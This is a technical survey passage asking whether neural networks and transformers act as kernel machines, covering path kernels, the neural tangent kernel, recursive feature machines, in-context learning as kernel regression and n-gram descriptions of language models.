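The most direct evidence about language models comes from *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that, with a skip connection, spreading attention more evenly can make tokens less alike if the head's value and output matrices tend to reverse the differences between tokens. Such heads are rare in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, and in most of these models' heads more even attention makes tokens more alike.

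These models seem to limit smoothing partly by averaging less. Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink. In others, each token attends to itself, so the head moves no information between positions and works somewhat like an MLP layer. Because both kinds of head do very little averaging, the theorems about repeated averaging are of little use in describing them.

### Composed kernels are still kernels

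Someone who favours the kernel reading can reply that stacking kernels produces another kernel. For pure averages this is easy to show. If the first layer's weights are $\alpha^{1}_{us}$ and the second layer's are $\alpha^{2}_{tu}$, then the two layers together give token $s$ the weight

$$\sum_u \alpha^{2}_{tu}\, \alpha^{1}_{us}$$

When one attention head reads the output of another, their combined attention weights are again non-negative and sum to one. For example, two previous-token heads in succession act as a single head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such combinations virtual attention heads.

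The combined kernel sometimes has a short description. Abdullaev and Nguyen point out that smoothing twice with the same kernel is the same as smoothing once with that kernel convolved with itself. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the bandwidth by $\sqrt 2$. But a transformer's heads all have different matrices, and they recompute their weights from vectors that earlier layers have changed. The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths through its attention layers alone.

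Reproducing kernels compose as well. If a feature map $\Phi$ represents one layer, applying it twice gives the two-layer kernel $\langle \Phi(\Phi(u)), \Phi(\Phi(v)) \rangle$. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, used kernels of this type to imitate multilayer networks. One of them corresponds to a layer of infinitely many ReLU neurons with random weights. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$ before the layer, their angle $\theta'$ afterwards satisfies

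$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The same formula, applied once per layer, describes a network of any depth. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one such layer and 0.49 after two. Composing kernels usually improved accuracy in Cho and Saul's classification tests, but an ordinary Gaussian kernel did best on half of the datasets.

The short formula exists because the weights are random, so only their average effect matters. In a trained transformer, $\Phi$ stands for the learned layers themselves. If $\Phi_t$ is the vector that the first nineteen layers compute at position $t$, the kernel of a head in layer 20 is $\exp(\Phi_t^\top W \Phi_s)$. This is exact, but evaluating it requires running all nineteen layers on the text.

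A table of the kernel's values would be impractical. The induction head's kernel depends on three tokens, so a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 125 trillion combinations, and each further token that matters multiplies that number by 50,000. The induction head still has a short description, which is that its kernel is large when the token before $s$ matches the token at $t$. Researchers found that rule by studying both heads, but a head in layer 20 may not have a similarly short rule.

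## Is a trained network a kernel machine over its training data?

We can write a trained network's output exactly as a sum over its training examples if training follows an idealised form of gradient descent, whatever layers the network has. The sum looks like a kernel machine, but in general its coefficients change with the input, and its kernel depends on the whole training run. The training examples play the role of stored points here, rather than the tokens of a text or the neurons of an MLP layer. Unlike a nearest-neighbour language model, which looks up training text while it runs, an ordinary network does not keep its examples, so they can affect its output only through the weights.

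### The path kernel

Domingos derives the sum in a few lines. Let $f(x; w)$ be the network's output for input $x$ with weights $w$, and let $\ell'_i$ be the derivative of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the output $f(x_i)$. If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, the weights follow the gradient flow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\, \nabla_w f(x_i)$$

The output for any other input $x$ changes only because the weights change, so the chain rule gives

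$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i), \qquad K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i)$$

The function $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. It is large when a small change in the weights that raises the output for $x_i$ also raises the output for $x$. Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

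This formula is exact for gradient flow. Domingos puts it in the form of a kernel machine by defining the path kernel as $K(x, x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$ and writing each term of the sum as $a_i K(x, x_i)$. The coefficient $a_i$ is minus the average of $\ell'_i$ over training, weighted by $K_t(x, x_i)$.

That weighting is the main weakness of the result, because it makes $a_i$ depend on the input $x$. Suppose training has two phases, each lasting one unit of time. For one training example, $-\ell'_i$ is 1 in the first phase and 0.2 in the second, when the network has nearly fitted the example. The table shows this example's contribution to the output for three inputs.

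| Input | Tangent kernel, phase 1 | Tangent kernel, phase 2 | Path kernel | Contribution | Coefficient |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | undefined |

Inputs A and B have the same path kernel value with the training example, so in an ordinary kernel machine the example would contribute equally to both. Here it contributes twice as much to A as to B. For C, the path kernel value is zero but the contribution is not, so no coefficient multiplied by the kernel value can produce the contribution.

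Domingos acknowledges in a remark that the coefficients and the constant term depend on $x$, and adds that one can instead move the loss derivative into the kernel and set every coefficient to −1. But the new function depends on the network's error at $x_i$ and not at $x$, so it is not symmetric in its two inputs and is no longer a reproducing kernel.

The kernel also depends on the training run. Computing it requires the weights at every moment of training, and those weights depend on all the examples and their labels. The data therefore determine both the kernel and the coefficients, whereas in a standard kernel machine, someone chooses the kernel before fitting the coefficients to the data.

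### An exact version for real training steps

Real training takes finite steps, and the gradient changes during each one. For a model whose output is $w^2$, a step from $w = 1$ to $w = 1.5$ raises the output by 1.25. Multiplying the step length of 0.5 by the gradient at the start of the step, which is 2, gives a rise of only 1, while using the average gradient along the step, which is 2.5, gives exactly 1.25.

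Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, use this fact to remove the approximation. They draw a straight line from the weights $w_s$ before a step to the weights after it, and average the gradient for the input $x$ along that line. The gradients for the training examples stay fixed at their values at the start, because those are the ones that gradient descent used. With step size $\varepsilon$, the change in the output is

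$$f_{s+1}(x) - f_s(x) = -\varepsilon \sum_i \ell'_{i,s} \int_0^1 \nabla_w f(x; w_s(t)) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i; w_s)\, dt$$

The coefficients $-\varepsilon\,\ell'_{i,s}$ no longer depend on $x$, but each step has its own kernel and coefficients. A network trained for 10,000 steps is therefore a sum of 10,000 kernel machines. This sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant throughout training.

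Classifiers trained with cross-entropy meet this condition if we treat the network's log probabilities as its outputs. The loss on an example is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. The kernel now reflects the network's remaining error, because the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the correct class's score is $1 - p$. This gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as the network's confidence rises from 50% to 99%, so an example that the network has already learned adds little to the kernel in later steps.

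Two conditions remain. The network must give the same output for every input before training, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel must also treat an input differently depending on whether it belongs to the training set, averaging its gradient in one case and fixing it in the other.

Bell and colleagues checked the formula on a small network that sorts points into three clusters, and it matched the network's outputs to within rounding error. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they needed 200 points along each training step to get an accurate match. Using only the gradient at the start of each step, as earlier versions of the path kernel do, gave visibly wrong predictions. Unlike those of an ordinary similarity measure, the kernel's values did not follow the distance between points, and in most directions they grew as the input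 moved away from the training data.

This description passes a replacement test by construction, but computing it requires the weights from every training step. For a billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps, storing those weights at two bytes each would take 200 terabytes.

Most language models are trained on random batches of examples with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using the sizes of recent gradients. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the path kernel to Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent and two other optimisers. For Adam, the kernel multiplies each entry of the gradients by a factor that changes during training. The result describes the expected output over all possible random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate, whereas any actual model is trained on one sequence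 of batches. The assumptions also exclude networks with ReLU neurons.

### When the kernel stays fixed

If the tangent kernel did not change during training, the main objection to the path kernel would disappear. We could take $K_t$ out of the integral as a fixed kernel $K_0$, and the coefficient of example $i$ would be $-\int \ell'_i\, dt$, which is the same for every input. With squared error and training to convergence, the result is ordinary kernel regression:

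$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i K_0(x, x_i), \qquad a = \mathbf K_0^{-1}(y - f_0(X))$$

Here $\mathbf K_0$ contains the kernel values between training examples, and $y - f_0(X)$ lists the errors before training. The kernel $K_0$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 and showed that it stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide networks whose random starting weights have a suitable scale.

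Width has this effect because a wide network can change its output without changing any one weight by much. Suppose the output is a sum over $m$ neurons divided by $\sqrt m$, and consider one weight in each neuron. The gradient of the output with respect to each of these weights is about $1/\sqrt m$, so raising the output by 1 requires moving each weight by about 0.1 with 100 neurons, but only 0.01 with 10,000. As the width grows, the change in each neuron approaches zero, so the gradients that define the kernel stay nearly constant.

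In this limit, the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights determine the kernel before training, so everything the network learns is in the coefficients.

Widening a single attention head is not enough to reach the Gaussian limit, as Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) explain in *Infinite attention*. The number of tokens stays the same as the head widens, so the random attention weights, which all the head's output dimensions share, never average out. With infinitely many heads, however, the layer's random output follows a Gaussian distribution described by a kernel.

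The scaling of the scores also matters. If a query and a key each have $d$ independent random entries of size about 1, their dot product has size about $\sqrt d$. Transformers divide by $\sqrt d$, which keeps the typical score near 1. Dividing by $d$ instead makes the mathematics easier, but with $d = 10{,}000$ the typical score is only 0.01, so attention gives all tokens nearly equal weight.

With the usual $\sqrt d$, Hron and colleagues obtain a simple formula only by leaving out the softmax, which turns the layer into a form of linear attention. If $\kappa_{ab}$ is the kernel between token $a$ of one text and token $b$ of another before the layer, its value afterwards is

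$$\kappa'_{ab} = \kappa_{ab} \sum_{i,j} \kappa_{ij}^2$$

Two tokens therefore count as more similar if their texts contain many other similar tokens. This kernel describes a layer with random weights, so it cannot describe what a trained head attends to. Kernels of this family moderately improved the best result for comparable kernel methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

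Some tasks require far more examples with any fixed kernel than with a method that learns features. We can prove this for sparse parity, where each input is a list of $d$ random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner does not know which $k$ positions determine the label.

Given $n$ training inputs, a kernel machine can only output combinations of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot, x_1), \ldots, K(\cdot, x_n)$. With a fixed kernel, these functions depend on the training inputs but not on the labels, so they contain no information about the secret positions. They span a space of at most $n$ dimensions. The possible tasks, one for each set of $k$ positions, are $\binom{d}{k}$ functions that are all perpendicular to one another, in the sense that the product of any two averages to zero over all inputs. If we project perpendicular functions of length 1 onto a space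 of $n$ dimensions, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most $n$. The part of a function outside the space is unavoidable error, so averaged over all possible sets of positions,

$$\text{mean squared error} \ge 1 - \frac{n}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For $d = 50$ and $k = 4$, there are 230,300 possible sets, so halving that error takes at least 115,150 examples. The labels contain enough information to identify the right set from far fewer examples. After 30 examples, a given wrong set has about one chance in a billion of fitting all the labels, so a program that checked every set would almost certainly find the right one.

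In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tested kernel methods that use the labels to relearn their measure of distance. In each of the following cases, the methods learned the task with fewer examples than a fixed kernel would need to do even moderately well.

| Secret positions (of 50) | Possible sets | Training examples | Minimum average error, any fixed kernel |
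|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 | 0.78 |

The learned distance depended almost entirely on the secret positions. When the other 46 positions don't affect the kernel, the four-position task has only 16 distinct inputs, so 50,000 examples are more than enough.

The bound does not apply to the path kernel, because that kernel changes with the labels. The network's gradients also change as its weights change. This weakens Domingos's suggestion that deep learning may not discover new representations, which he bases on the network predicting with the gradients of a function fixed in advance. In a network that learns sparse parity efficiently, the tangent kernel has to adapt to the secret positions, and the formula does not explain how.

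### Kernels that learn their own metric

The methods in the parity experiment are recursive feature machines, which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced. They may be the strongest modern case for describing networks with kernels, because they are kernel machines and they learn features. They use a kernel with an adjustable matrix $M$:

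$$K_M(x, z) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma \sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right)$$

At first $M$ is the identity, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm fits a kernel machine $f$ to the data, then replaces $M$ with the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$M = \frac1n \sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The gradients are with respect to the input, not the weights. The algorithm then fits a kernel machine with the new $M$ and repeats the process a few times.

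For example, if the first fit is $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, its gradient is $(3, 1)$ everywhere, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving one unit along the first axis now covers a distance of 3, and one unit along the second covers a distance of 1. Two inputs that differ by $(1, -3)$ are at distance zero because $f$ gives them the same output. Distances under this metric are larger in directions that change the prediction more.

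Radhakrishnan and colleagues took the idea from a pattern they found in neural networks, called the neural feature ansatz. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the matrix $W^\top W$ determines which directions of its input the layer stretches. In trained fully connected networks, this matrix was nearly proportional to the AGOP of the rest of the network with respect to that layer's input. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

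The resulting kernel machines reproduce several behaviours of neural networks:

- On the same 121 datasets, they averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning, 82.7% for a neural tangent kernel and 79.4% for neural networks.
- On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the most important direction in $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with the one in a network's first layer.
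- When a small star in the corner of each picture gave away whether it showed a truck or an aeroplane, repeated updates of $M$ focused the kernel on the star and raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 100%. Accuracy on the training pictures was 100% from the start.

The last result resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found grokking in recursive feature machines that learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

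Matching a network's behaviour is still weaker evidence than matching its mechanism. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* replaces the AGOP with a different matrix, which follows from the fact that the gradient is zero when training has converged. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, a penalty on large weights, any weight matrix $W$ that multiplies a vector $h$ must then satisfy

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_i (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h(x_i)^\top$$

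Unlike the ansatz, this equation has a proof, and the paper constructs cases where it holds while the ansatz fails almost completely. Both versions of the algorithm reached 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 61, but they learned different matrices from the same data. On tabular data, their accuracies were 85.2% and 85.1%. If two learned metrics can solve a task equally well, we cannot infer from good accuracy which one a network uses.

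A recursive feature machine also learns only one linear transformation of the raw input, which corresponds to a network's first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave the extension to transformers for future work. According to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026), researchers have since used these machines to monitor and steer AI models, among other applications. Such a monitor can detect a property in a language model's activations, but it relies on the model to compute those activations.

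### What the transformer's own kernel can learn

Many language tasks depend on relations between positions, and a transformer's architecture can help with these even if its kernel stays fixed. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi et al., 2024) studies tasks such as labelling a pair of symbols +1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. The test symbols never appear in training.

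In a fully connected network with a fixed kernel, the kernel value for two texts depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with AA, BB or AB, so all these kernel values are equal and the kernel machine gives CC and CD the same output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that even without a fixed kernel, fully connected networks trained in the usual ways cannot solve the task for new symbols, however much data they get.

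A transformer's kernel also depends on which positions within one text match each other, because attention compares them. Suppose the kernel is 3 for two "same" pairs with no symbols in common, and 2 for any other two pairs with no symbols in common. If the coefficients of the "same" examples add up to 2 and those of the "different" examples add up to −2.5, then the new pair CC gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 2.5 = 1 and CD gets 2 × 2 − 2 × 2.5 = −1, so CC is correctly labeled "same" and CD "different".

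Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that this works for any finite set of such templates, as long as no text fits two of them. The error shrinks with more examples and a wider variety of symbols in the training data. Their proof covers an infinitely wide, one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final weights and the rest stay random. The model learns an abstract rule without learning any features because its architecture already compares tokens with one another.

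The same architecture has trouble when the answer is a symbol that did not appear in training. The simplest such task is copying the input. For an attention-only model with a very large embedding dimension, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that early training does not reduce the loss on unseen symbols. This is because the updates to the value and output matrices involve only the vectors of symbols in the training data, and in a high-dimensional space a new symbol's vector is almost perpendicular to all of those.

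Adding a learned multiple of the identity matrix to the product of the value and output matrices solves this problem, because the identity copies every vector equally well. A similar term in the product of the query and key matrices makes it easier to detect matching tokens. Making both changes to a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model added 288 parameters and lowered its perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles from 16.83 to 16.40. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 behave as though they had such a term, so training can apparently produce it.

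### Fine-tuning a language model

A fixed kernel might describe a pretrained model better than one trained from scratch, because the pretrained model already has useful features and may need only small changes. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. They computed the tangent kernel (the empirical NTK) at the pretrained weights, used it for kernel regression on 14 language tasks, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The table shows accuracy on five of the tasks with 64 examples per class.

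| Task | Fine-tuning | Empirical NTK |
|--|--|--|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. This depended on a prompt that turned each task into filling in a blank, such as adding "It was ..." to a review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Without a prompt, the difference between the two methods reached 16 points on tasks where it had been at most 3. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, which may be why the kernel did badly there.

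Similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning works like kernel regression, so Malladi and colleagues also checked two properties directly. If fine-tuning does work this way, the output should change nearly linearly with the weights, and the kernel should stay nearly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed, but the thresholds, which the researchers set by hand, were lenient. A linear approximation passed if it achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and a kernel counted as fixed if its relative change was below 2. On AG News, the kernel predicted well even though fine-tuning with Adam failed the linearity test.

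These experiments used one fairly small model and at most a few hundred examples per task. The kernel is computed from the pretrained weights, so it already reflects what the model learned from billions of words. Even where the kernel description is accurate, it explains only how the model adapts its existing features to a new task, not how it learned or computes those features.

### Features in the empirical kernel

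The empirical kernel may still help researchers find those features. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, computes the kernel for every pair of inputs in a dataset and takes the leading eigenvectors of that matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input, so it can serve as a candidate feature. The method does not assume that the kernel stayed fixed during training.

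Lin first tested it on networks that had learned addition modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. In a network with one hidden layer, the leading 56 eigenvectors spanned almost the same space as the waves for the two numbers being added. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the overlap was 27.5 for the waves of the first number, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors. The next 56 matched the waves for the sum and difference, with an overlap of 26.5 for the sum. A small transformer uses only a few frequencies, which vary from one training run to another, and Lin could identify those from the eigenvectors as well.

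The first match should be interpreted with some caution, because it was present before training and so reflects the architecture. The second developed during training and grew fastest around when the network began to do well on new sums.

Lin also tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, using simple children's stories. The eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than an equal number of principal components of the model's activations. Grammar is an easy test, though, because people can label parts of speech in advance, and finding an unfamiliar feature in a larger model would be harder.

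### Which examples mattered, and how the network used them

Describing a trained network as a kernel machine over its training data is most useful for tracing a prediction to the examples that influenced it. In the path kernel formula, each example has its own term, and the examples with the largest terms moved the output most during training.

These terms do not show how the output would change if an example were removed from training. Suppose the training data consist of a single example that appears twice, and the network fits it exactly. Each copy accounts for half of the change in the output. If we delete one copy and train again, the other accounts for all of the change, and the output is the same as before. In a larger dataset, deleting an example also changes the path the weights take during training, which changes the kernel values for all the other examples.

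A fixed kernel makes such questions easier to answer, since we can delete examples and solve the regression again without retraining the network. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the empirical NTK this way to calculate Shapley values for fine-tuned language models. An example's Shapley value is the change in a prediction when the example is added to the training set, averaged over every possible order of adding the examples. With the two copies, the one added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. The method is only as reliable as the kernel's approximation of fine-tuning, which would be poor on a task like TREC.

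Knowing which examples mattered does not reveal the steps of the computation. To see why, consider how one weight matrix contributes to the tangent kernel. If the matrix multiplies a vector $h$, and $\delta$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the result, the gradient for the matrix is $\delta h^\top$. For two inputs, the matrix therefore adds

$$(\delta \cdot \delta')\,(h \cdot h')$$

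to the kernel. (In a transformer, this becomes a sum over all pairs of positions in the two texts.) Two examples count as similar if the matrix receives similar vectors for both and if its results affect the output in similar ways. But $h$ comes from all the earlier layers and $\delta$ depends on the later ones, so we have to run the network forwards and backwards to get them. The kernel compares the results of the computation without describing how the network produced them.

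Researchers do know the steps that Lin's small transformer follows. It turns each number into waves, combines them with trigonometric identities and adds up the results so that they reinforce only the correct answer. A list of the training sums that most influenced its answer to 14 + 20 modulo 29 would not reveal this procedure. The eigenvectors reveal more of it because they pick out the waves, but Lin could recognise them only because other researchers had already worked out the algorithm.

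## How much of a whole model's behaviour have kernel descriptions predicted?

Kernel descriptions have predicted the outputs of some small image generators closely, and those of small language models only partly. The best results are for convolutional networks, which are not transformers. For these, an average over patches of training images typically accounts for about 90% of the variation in a generated picture. For language models, a fixed rule that looks for matching training text picks the model's most probable next token about half the time. (The path kernel matches every output by construction, so its agreement is not a prediction in this sense.)

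### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt might list several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with a new review. Kernel regression would predict the new review's label by averaging the given labels, with the most weight on those of the most similar reviews.

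Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models learn from examples in a prompt by kernel regression, with their internal representations as the stored inputs. They prove that Bayesian inference on such prompts approaches the Nadaraya–Watson formula as the number of examples grows. The proof concerns an ideal reasoner with many examples, while real prompts often contain only a few. They also report that attention and hidden features in language models behave like kernel regression during in-context learning. This similarity does not establish how much later layers add to the answer.

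A transformer can certainly carry out the computation. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, construct one that does so without any error. The prompt contains pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ and a new input $x$. The early layers fill $n$ blank tokens, one per example, with the number $-\|x - x_i\|^2/h^2$ and a copy of $y_i$. In the last layer, a single head uses the first of these as its attention score and the second as its value, so it returns

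$$\frac{\sum_i \exp(-\|x - x_i\|^2/h^2)\, y_i}{\sum_j \exp(-\|x - x_j\|^2/h^2)}$$

The early layers compute the distances explicitly, so keys with large norms get no extra weight. Every layer except the last uses ReLU attention instead of softmax, which makes the design slightly different from an ordinary transformer.

The construction shows only what some choice of weights would do. To see what training produces, Shen and colleagues trained transformers on prompts of this kind, with outputs generated by smooth functions. In examples with 8, 16 and 32 pairs, the last layer's attention scores closely followed a Gaussian kernel. This is good evidence that training can produce something like kernel regression when the task is to estimate a smooth function, but the evidence does not extend to language.

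Their theorem about learning from data is also far from practical conditions. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, one term in its error bound is $nD^3/\sqrt{\Gamma}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in each input and $\Gamma$ is the number of training tasks. With $n = 32$ examples and $D = 10$, this term falls below 1 only after more than a billion tasks.

Other researchers think that transformers learn from a prompt in a different way. Wang, Henao and Carin (2024), in *Transformer In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, conclude from analysis and experiments that the layers carry out gradient descent on an underlying function. For numerical outputs and a reproducing kernel $K$, one step is

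$$f_{k+1}(x) = f_k(x) + \eta \sum_i \big(y_i - f_k(x_i)\big) K(x, x_i)$$

Starting from zero, the first step of gradient descent gives a kernel-weighted sum of the outputs, which resembles an average. Each later step corrects the remaining errors on the examples, and enough steps produce a kernel machine that fits them all. The averaging and gradient descent accounts therefore make different predictions. The experiments supporting gradient descent include a demonstration on ImageNet photographs, but none on a general-purpose language model.

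The stored points could also be whole prompts. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) replaces the transformer with kernel regression using a fixed kernel. Each stored input is a training prompt containing examples of a linear function, and each stored output is the answer to that prompt's final question. If a fixed kernel can learn in context this way, as stated in the title, then success at in-context learning is not by itself evidence that a model averages over the examples in the current prompt.

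### Counting matches in the training text

The simplest stored-example description of a language model is a table of what followed each phrase in its training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested rules of this kind. Each rule takes up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then finds every match in the training text and predicts each next token in proportion to how often that token followed a match.

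Each rule is a kernel-weighted average. Its kernel is 1 for a training context that matches and 0 for one that doesn't, and its stored outputs are the tokens that came next. Suppose the training text contains "the tired dog" four times, followed by "slept" three times and "barked" once, and "the brown dog" eight times, followed by "slept" twice and "barked" six times. After "the tired dog", the rule that keeps all three words gives "slept" a probability of 75%. The rule with a wildcard in the middle also matches "the brown dog", so it gives "slept" a probability of 5/12, or 42%, and makes "barked" more likely.

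Nguyen compared the rules with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories and a 1.4-billion-parameter one trained on Wikipedia, using text that was in neither model's training data. The table shows how often the rule and the model gave the same token the highest probability.

| Rules allowed | Stories | Wikipedia |
|--|--|--|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent phrase with a match | 56.7% | 43.9% |
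| Any number of recent tokens, best choice each time | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Any tokens kept or dropped, best choice each time | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Wildcards as well, best choice each time | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Only the first row is a prediction. For the others, Nguyen looked at the model's output for each token and then picked the rule whose probabilities came closest. In the example, if the model gives "slept" a probability of 70%, the first rule is closer, and if it gives 40%, the wildcard rule is. The top token agrees in both cases, although nothing told us in advance which rule to use. With seven tokens and wildcards there are 378 different rules to pick from. (The headline figures of 79% and 68% come from choosing the rule by a slightly different measure of closeness.)

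Nguyen acknowledges this limit and calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. He also checked that the high agreement did not come merely from having so many rules. A set with one rule per vocabulary word could always match the top token, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance between the best rule's probabilities and the model's was 0.27 for stories and 0.39 for Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for the fixed rule. Even a rule chosen with hindsight therefore misses a substantial part of the model's distribution.

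The fixed rule for Wikipedia hardly improves beyond four tokens. Longer phrases are more specific but have fewer matches, so the prediction often depends on very few occurrences, as it does when a kernel's bandwidth is too narrow. The transformer, unlike the fixed rule, can avoid this problem, and the gap between the first and last rows suggests that it does so in large part by choosing which tokens to compare.

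During training, the models' predictions for the stories first came closer to rules that use four tokens or fewer, then moved away from them while still approaching rules that use six or seven. Rules worked best for predictions that stayed nearly the same across five training runs with the data in different orders, even when the phrase was rare in the training text.

### Nearest neighbours in the model's own space

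Exact matching treats "tired" and "weary" as unrelated. A nearest-neighbour language model avoids this by comparing vectors that a trained transformer computes. It stores one vector for each position in the training text, along with the token that came next. To predict the next token in a new text, it retrieves the stored vectors closest to the current one and gives the token stored with each a weight that falls exponentially with distance. It then mixes the resulting probability distribution with the transformer's prediction.

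In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), this mixture lowered validation perplexity by 1.9. It helped most with rare patterns. In one case, several retrieved passages shared the phrase "impact on the" with the test text, but almost all the weight went to the single most relevant one. When a second transformer, trained until it had memorised the data, replaced the lookup, the mixture lowered perplexity by only 0.1.

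These results are evidence against interpreting an ordinary language model as a nearest-neighbour average over its training text. If the transformer already computed that average, mixing it in would not change the model's predictions.

Such an average also has trouble with questions that need more than one fact. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found that nearest-neighbour models do very well on tasks that depend on memory and poorly on those that combine several pieces of information. Even with perfect retrieval, the models still failed to determine the correct answers. If the question is the capital of the state containing Dallas, one stored sentence might continue with "Texas" and another with "Austin", and an average gives some weight to each. It has no step that takes "Texas" from the first lookup and uses it in the second. The "Texas" neurons that Arora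 and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the transformer does have such a step.

### Similar strings, block by block

In *Beyond Self-Attention*, Pather (2024) tried to describe every block of a much smaller model in terms of its training text. He trained the model, a transformer with six blocks and 10.8 million parameters, to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. He hypothesises that each block associates the current text with a class of strings from the training data, and that the block's output encodes which characters followed those strings.

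To test this, he took a ten-character prompt and recorded the MLP output of each of the model's six blocks. For each block, he found all the ten-character training strings that gave a similar output and counted the characters that followed them. He then combined the six sets of counts, using fixed weights, to predict the next character. For the prompt "And only l", the first block had 94 matching strings, all ending in "y l", including "l gladly l" and "hen they l". The table compares the combined prediction with the model's.

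| Next character | Model | Similar strings |
|--|--|--|
| i | 0.437 | 0.363 |
| o | 0.204 | 0.265 |
| a | 0.195 | 0.213 |
| e | 0.160 | 0.147 |

Over 20,000 prompts, the average Hellinger distance between the two distributions was 0.17, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For comparison, Pather trained the same model three more times from different random starting weights, and the average distance between those copies and the original was about 0.11. The approximation is about 60% further from the model than a retrained copy is, which is impressive for such a simple procedure. In the worst case, however, the distance was 0.9994, meaning the distributions barely overlapped.

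Some features of the test make the agreement higher than it would be on new text. All the prompts came from the training text, so each prompt is in its own list of similar strings and contributes the character that really followed it. "And only l" is one of the 94. The model had also partly memorised that text, with a loss of 0.93 on training data and 1.51 on validation data. Pather set the similarity thresholds and the weights by hand to get the best match. The weights heavily favour the fifth block, which contributes about 84% of the combined count for "And only l" if every string occurs equally often.

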